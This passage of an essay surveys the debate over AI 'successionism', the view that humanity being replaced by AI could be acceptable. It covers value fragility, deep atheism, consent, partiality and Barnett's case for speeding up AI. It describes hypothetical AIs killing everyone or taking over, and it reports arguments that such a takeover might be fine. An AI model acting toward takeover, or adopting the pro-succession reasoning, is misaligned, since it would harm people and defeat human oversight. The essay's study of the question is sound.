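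Hanson replies that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith thinks this shows very little, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would also be glad that nobody had prevented their existence. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves, after reflection, would be glad that they had left us alone. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, he would have made a mistake by his own standards if he had prevented its abolition. But Hanson can't use this answer, because it depends on reason having guided the change in values, and he denies that it did.

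Carlsmith also rejects the idea that AI safety researchers are simply prejudiced against machines. People like Yudkowsky are generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs and don't mind that they are made of silicon. It is also not always wrong to fear those who differ from us. If Bob likes murder, we have good reason to keep him away from power. Every ethical view also has to draw lines somewhere to explain why we may own a laptop but not a slave.

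Still, he thinks writers on AI risk pay too little attention to the tension between controlling AIs and respecting them, and he feels uneasy about trying to shape the values of future beings. He argues that deciding which of two people will exist doesn't brainwash either of them, but that modern AI training is less like that and raises more serious worries about brainwashing. These concerns are reasons to be careful about how people control AI, but they don't show that the danger from AI is imaginary.

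### Whether doom can be comfortable

Comfort might also explain belief in catastrophe. LessWrong, the rationalist forum where much of this debate takes place, selected Kulveit's post for wider attention. The commenter who announced the selection wondered whether they themselves found a very high estimate of the chance of doom comfortable, but wasn't sure. Someone who already expects the worst is hardly hurt by more bad news, and can keep working for the sake of dignity without feeling that the fate of the world depends on their success.

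Another reader mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that some people enjoy feeling that they have a secret insight on which a great deal depends. That reader thought this might be part of why a few people worry about AI, but not the main reason most serious people do. A successionist could say the same about Kulveit's theory.

### The evidence

To choose between these explanations, we would need to know more about who holds which views and when they adopted them. Critch's and Teslo's rough estimates can't test Kulveit's prediction that successionism becomes more appealing with closeness to advanced AI, because they don't show how anyone's views have changed.

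Polls about AI risk don't usually ask whether people would welcome being replaced by AI. In a 2023 YouGov survey of 20,810 American adults, quoted in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might cause the end of the human race, and 69% appeared to support a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. Younger people seemed more worried than older ones. These figures make it unlikely that most Americans would welcome replacement, but they don't show whether people who aren't worried think extinction is improbable or wouldn't mind it.

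Better evidence would come from following the same people over several years. If working on AI creates dissonance and successionism relieves it, researchers should become more favourable to succession after they join an AI company, especially those who already believed that AI was dangerous. If the companies merely attract people who like the idea, new recruits should already favour succession more than other people do. Neither Kulveit nor his commenters cite a study of this kind.

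There is more evidence about cognitive dissonance in general, and some of it is discouraging for Kulveit. In a standard experiment, psychologists ask people to write an essay against their own opinion. Some participants feel free to refuse and others have little choice. Dissonance theory predicts that those who chose freely will move further towards the position in their essay, because they can't say someone made them write it. A 2024 replication by David Vaidis and colleagues, with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries, found no significant difference in attitude between the two groups. It did find that people who freely wrote against their own opinion ended up with different attitudes from people who freely wrote about something neutral.

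People's actions may therefore still change their views, but the experiment gives little reason to believe that dissonance is the cause. Participants might, for example, have persuaded themselves while looking for arguments to put in the essay. Writing one essay is also very different from spending a career on a technology that one believes could kill everyone, so the result doesn't refute Kulveit. But it does suggest another way for AI researchers to become successionists. Someone who often has to defend work on AI might come to believe the defence without ever feeling guilty.

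## Why do critics say that replacing humanity with AI would be wrong?

How people come to favour succession doesn't settle whether their reasons are good, and several critics have tried to show that they aren't. Some argue that the AIs likely to replace us would make a nearly worthless future. Others think replacement would be wrong even if the AIs led wonderful lives.

### Intelligence without good values

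Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a nearly worthless future. He starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind can combine high intelligence with almost any goal. Carlsmith remarked in a 2024 lecture that a chess engine won't start helping the meek, however strong it becomes. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might understand human ethics perfectly well and still have no reason to act on it.

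In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" would contain almost nothing of worth. (Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use to revise their morals.) He imagines a mind that has nearly all our values but doesn't get bored, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. Another mind constantly feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but never does either. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky isn't sure this third kind of mind is possible.

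Yudkowsky argues that a successful mind need not get bored, because an efficient mind would explore only until it had found a good option and then mostly repeat it. He considers wanting novelty for its own sake a quirk of human evolution. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and adds that we might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved them independently.

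His objection therefore doesn't depend on preserving biological humans. He would welcome a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, and expects one "if things go right". As a child he read science fiction in which the villains enslaved aliens and AIs for being different, and he writes of these books, "I once believed them." He still shares their tolerance, but no longer thinks that a wonderfully strange future will appear if people give up control. He thinks someone has to want such a future and work for it, which a paperclip maximiser wouldn't do.

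Yudkowsky admits that he is judging the future by human standards. In the comments on the essay, Robin Hanson asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce values like ours. Yudkowsky replied that we call the result fortunate because we judge it by the values it gave us. A paperclip maximiser would presumably approve of its own future for the same reason. But this does little to help most successionists, because they also reject a future of paperclips. Daniel Faggella, for example, requires the AI that replaces humanity to be conscious.

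In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they want humanity to build superintelligence someday, and they call a future locked into present-day human values "outright dystopian". But they think killing everyone would be a tragedy in itself, and they expect that if we rush, the AIs we get would leave the galaxies empty. In a parable Soares wrote in 2023, an engineer is reassured because an AI's values will probably be complex. The AI kills everyone and fills the universe with puppet shows that nobody is there to watch, though no two speeches in them are alike.

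Critics also answer people who think a tolerant person should let AIs pursue their own values. They argue that most possible minds would not return the tolerance, and that a powerful enough one would prevent any other civilisation from existing near it.

People disagree about whether the AIs we build would be like this. Matthew Barnett, one of the writers Kulveit quotes on inevitability, points out that our data and training methods will shape future AIs, so we shouldn't imagine minds picked at random. Soares expects training to produce a messy mix of drives, and thinks an AI's eventual goals will depend on how it happens to sort them out. Yudkowsky adds that reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but not its goals. That is a good reason not to assume that an AI that behaves well today will always want what we want, but we can't tell from it how much of our values an AI could keep.

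### How much a small mistake costs

Whether an AI with values different from ours would produce a good future depends partly on how the things we value combine. Suppose a civilisation divides 30 units of resources among joy, novelty and companionship, and the worth of its future is the three amounts multiplied together. The best division is 10 units each, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. An AI that ignores novelty would choose 15, 0 and 15, which gives 15 × 0 × 15 = 0.

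If the worth of the future is instead the sum of the three square roots, the best division is still 10 each, which gives about 9.5. The AI that ignores novelty gets about 7.7, a loss of only 18%. It has made the same mistake as in the first case, but value is much less fragile here.

The loss also depends on the kind of mistake. If worth is the product and the AI merely undervalues novelty, it might choose 12, 6 and 12, which gives 864, a loss of less than 14%. Yudkowsky's examples mostly leave out something essential, and Carlsmith cites Katja Grace's observation that these are rather specific ways of being slightly different. Elsewhere Yudkowsky claims more broadly that if you began to alter an exact specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly.

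The best argument Carlsmith has found for the broader claim is "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimise for it. Two sets of values can lead to the same ordinary choices, such as whether to give to charity, but to completely different views of the best possible arrangement of all the matter in the universe. Carlsmith borrows an analogy from Scott Alexander, in which several San Francisco train lines share the same track as far as West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which you take to get there, but then end up on opposite sides of the map. The analogy shows how a small difference in values could become a large one, but not that every small difference will, and Carlsmith says that someone still needs to explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

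The argument also depends on something optimising the universe very hard. One commenter on *Value is Fragile* agreed that relentlessly pursuing a slightly wrong goal would make the universe dull, but thought this could happen only if a single AI gained an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. Carlsmith doubts that competition between AIs would help much by itself, since an AI making staples and an AI making thumbtacks might divide the universe between them and still leave no humans in it.

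### Deep atheism

Carlsmith calls the outlook behind Yudkowsky's argument "deep atheism." A deep atheist doesn't believe that a good God made the world, and also refuses to trust anything that might take God's place, such as nature or intelligence. Nature produced wasps whose larvae eat living caterpillars from the inside, and nothing underlying nature guarantees that things will turn out well. As Carlsmith describes the view, intelligence can help us reach our goals but can't set them. In his lecture, he adds that competition can't be trusted either, because the most powerful competitor wins, and anyone willing to sacrifice goodness for power has an advantage.

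Successionists often trust some process to produce a good future. Guillaume Verdon trusts a physical process that favours whatever captures the most energy, and Larry Page expected the best of many competing intelligences to win. A deep atheist would say that they still hope, as religious believers do, that all will be well, though they no longer believe in the God who would have justified that hope.

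Some philosophers would defend the hope that smarter beings will be morally better. Moral realists think there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants, and perhaps a superintelligence would discover them as it would discover mathematical truths. On this view, even an AI built to maximise paperclips would recognise that its goal was wrong and change it. Carlsmith notes that few realists are confident enough of this to skip training AIs to behave well. Many say instead that an AI could know what is good without caring about it. If they are right, moral realism gives successionists little reason to expect smarter AIs to be morally better.

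Deep atheism gives us a reason to distrust a successor we know little about, but that reason weakens as we learn more, so it can't rule out every successor. Carlsmith argues that anyone who follows the evidence can come to trust a parent, an institution or a natural process that deserves it. The same should be true of an AI whose values people had studied for a long time.

Michael Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, is more hopeful about the universe. He accepts that it seems indifferent to us, but is astonished that tiny physical systems like humans can understand their surroundings and make parts of them safe, for example with immune systems and courts. We can easily imagine a universe that no creature inside it could understand or control. He calls his position "optimistic cosmism". It is a good reply to the gloomier side of deep atheism, but not to the case against succession,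 because someone has to build and maintain the safe places Nielsen admires. He also says the prospect of superintelligence is testing his optimism.

### When other people look like paperclippers

Carlsmith warns that this way of thinking can turn people against one another. The Goodhart argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or with life in an experience machine, which are among Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future. Utilitarians who want to maximise pleasure and those who want only to minimise suffering may agree about most things today, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty.

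If small differences in values are fatal, other people threaten what you value as much as a paperclip-maximizing AI does, and the only safe plan is to take control yourself. You would also have to act quickly, because reading a book or falling in love might change your values. Carlsmith says Yudkowsky doesn't believe this, but he thinks some of Yudkowsky's assumptions push toward it.

One reply is that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended, and a deep atheist should suspect it is wishful thinking. He does believe that a great many people would create a future far better than paperclips. But if a future can be valuable despite the differences between people, it might also be valuable despite some differences between people and AIs, so this answer weakens both the case against succession and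 the case for a human dictator.

Carlsmith would rather not ask whose values should rule the universe. People have always wanted different things, and they can live together partly because checks and balances keep anyone from gaining absolute power, and partly because they respect boundaries. *The technology of liberalism* quotes Carlsmith's description of Yudkowsky's AI nightmare as "the nightmare of all-boundaries-eroded". Yudkowsky once asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens who practised something like factory farming. A nice person might try to escape and change the aliens' society, but wouldn't slaughter them all.

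On this view, an AI that killed us would wrong us even if it then put our atoms to good use. People would owe something in return to AIs that had different values but lived peacefully with us. But norms alone wouldn't protect us from a much stronger AI that didn't care about them. Carlsmith agrees that goodness must be backed by enough power to defend it, but denies that this requires a dictatorship.

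### Preferring one's own kind

Nina Panickssery objects to replacing humanity with AI because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her own family to strangers with similar qualities. She wouldn't agree to the death or sterilisation of her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she sees no reason to agree to it on behalf of humanity. Her objection doesn't depend on predicting what AIs will value, and she agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral worth that required a biological human body.

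The objection applies to well-behaved AI too. Panickssery thinks the risk that AI will wipe us out is low, and is more troubled by people in AI safety who would choose a sufficiently good AI over human descendants. But if extinction were nearly inevitable, she would want us to build a worthy successor.

She could accept humans changing very gradually if each generation came from the last and endorsed the next, as happened when our ancestors became human. She distinguishes this from a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become wise and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. She might even accept a faithful computer simulation of her family and their descendants, if every life in it was fully lived.

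One reader replied that people also have an inborn urge to hurt those who oppose them, and rightly try to suppress it. The reader is right that a preference's biological origin doesn't show that we should act on it, but Panickssery's preference doesn't have to rest on biology. Many people would still favour their children after careful thought, and most moral views leave some room for this. But favouring your children usually means helping them first, and it doesn't entitle you to do whatever you like to other people's children. Similarly, partiality towards humanity could justify keeping it alive without justifying cruelty to AIs.

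An AI could claim the same right to prefer other AIs. Panickssery can accept this, since she doesn't expect a stranger to love her family more than their own. If both sides have this right, humans have a strong reason not to create a powerful rival. Once the rival exists, partiality can't settle a dispute between it and humans, and they will need rules of the kind Carlsmith describes.

### The plastic forest

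The "Alignment and Succession" series uses a parable to defend attachment to what we already have. You are walking in a forest when a "Forest Successionist" offers to replace the forest with plastic plants and drones that have more of whatever you like about it. You say that real plants grow, smell good, rustle in the wind and have bugs living in them. The successionist promises that advanced technology can supply more of those qualities too, and calls you a backward hominid for refusing.

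You may be unable to list everything you value about the forest. If someone increases only the qualities on your list, the others may disappear. The series argues that this is even more likely with love, happiness or meaning, which are harder to define than a forest. It raises the same objection to the claim that complexity is what matters, because random noise is the most complex thing possible by one standard mathematical definition. The parable closely resembles Yudkowsky's argument about fragility, but it starts with something the reader already loves.

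A commenter objected that a plastic forest is obviously worse than a real one, and suggested a better alternative. It would have trees as tall as redwoods, with natural handholds and walkways between them. It would also have fireflies, peaches and streams, but no mosquitoes, and its bears would never attack anyone. The commenter would gladly replace some of the poorer forests with this one, but not every forest. Loggers have already changed most American forests beyond recognition, so refusing all change wouldn't preserve the originals.

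This is a fair criticism. The parable is a good reason to distrust a replacement designed from a short list of virtues, but it can't show that nothing could be better than what we have. It also leaves out that people, unlike a forest, have opinions about being replaced.

The series therefore also appeals to the "territoriality" it recommends, the right to protect yourself without first having to justify doing so. The same commenter asked why AI companies couldn't be just as territorial about their businesses, or AIs about the whole universe. A right to defend your own home doesn't include a right to take everyone else's, so it wouldn't entitle AIs to the whole universe. But it also wouldn't prevent the gradual loss of the economy to machines that Critch fears, because that could happen without violating anyone's property rights.

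### Consent and irreversibility

Kulveit objects that the people now alive have not agreed to be replaced. Most would presumably refuse, and a few AI developers have no obvious authority to decide for them. Kulveit also objects that nobody could undo extinction if it turned out to be a mistake, whereas people who wait can still change their minds.

He also argues that thinking some succession might be good someday doesn't commit anyone to accepting the one we are now likely to get. Someone who hopes to retire eventually hasn't agreed to lose their job tomorrow. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction when they say humanity should build superintelligence someday but back off for now.

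Requiring consent would still allow some kinds of succession. People might one day find AIs so wise and lovable that they chose to raise them instead of having children. If nobody had tricked or pressured them, Kulveit's first objection would no longer apply, although Panickssery's might. A majority vote would be harder to judge, because those who voted against succession would lose their future too.

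### Impartiality and people alive today

Barnett argues that delaying AI has downsides that critics of succession often overlook. He also argues that an AI takeover would be unlike an asteroid that destroys all complex life, because AIs could carry on civilisation and might fill the universe with beings whose lives go well. An impartial utilitarian, who counts everyone's welfare equally, has no reason to care whether those beings are human. Barnett therefore suspects that the usual case for delaying AI relies on an unstated preference for the human species.

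He grants that a utilitarian could oppose succession because AIs might not be conscious or might cause great suffering, but says people seldom provide evidence for this. He thinks an AI civilisation could be worth more or less than ours, and that we shouldn't assume it will be worth less. Critics answered that treating the two as comparable also needs evidence, and that shared genes and culture tie future humans to our values much more closely than AIs are tied to them. The charge of species bias also does not apply to Yudkowsky, who expects the future to be terrible for almost any kind of mind.

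Barnett compares AI succession to the way each generation dies and is replaced by the next. But parents usually want their children to outlive them, and they share much more with them than they may share with an AI. One critic added that we inherit obligations from earlier generations and pass them on to later ones, so we have no right to give away our descendants' influence.

Barnett cares especially about his family, his friends and other people now alive, and thinks this is a reason to develop AI quickly. In one calculation he supposes that pausing AI for ten years would cut the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. If AI could have saved the roughly 68 million people who would die each year, the pause would result in 680 million deaths, about 8.3% of the world's population. To prevent as many deaths as it caused, the pause would have to reduce the risk by about 0.8 percentage points a year.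 One critic expected a pause to reduce it by more than that.

The calculation favors AI because it assumes that new medicine would save everyone from the first day onward. It also gives no weight to future generations. It may support building AI sooner, but it doesn't support letting AI replace us, because loyalty to living people is a reason not to kill them. Barnett himself says that human extinction would be terrible for those alive at the time.

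Barnett and Panickssery disagree more about what should happen afterwards. She wants humanity to have descendants, while he sees little special value in the species once the people he cares about are gone. He asks us to choose between two futures. In one, everyone alive gets another hundred years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens inherit the world. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies in pain, and a new population of humans replaces them. Barnett suspects that most people would choose the aliens. They probably would, but that future also gives everyone alive a century of happiness, so someone could choose it and still care a great deal about whether humanity continues.
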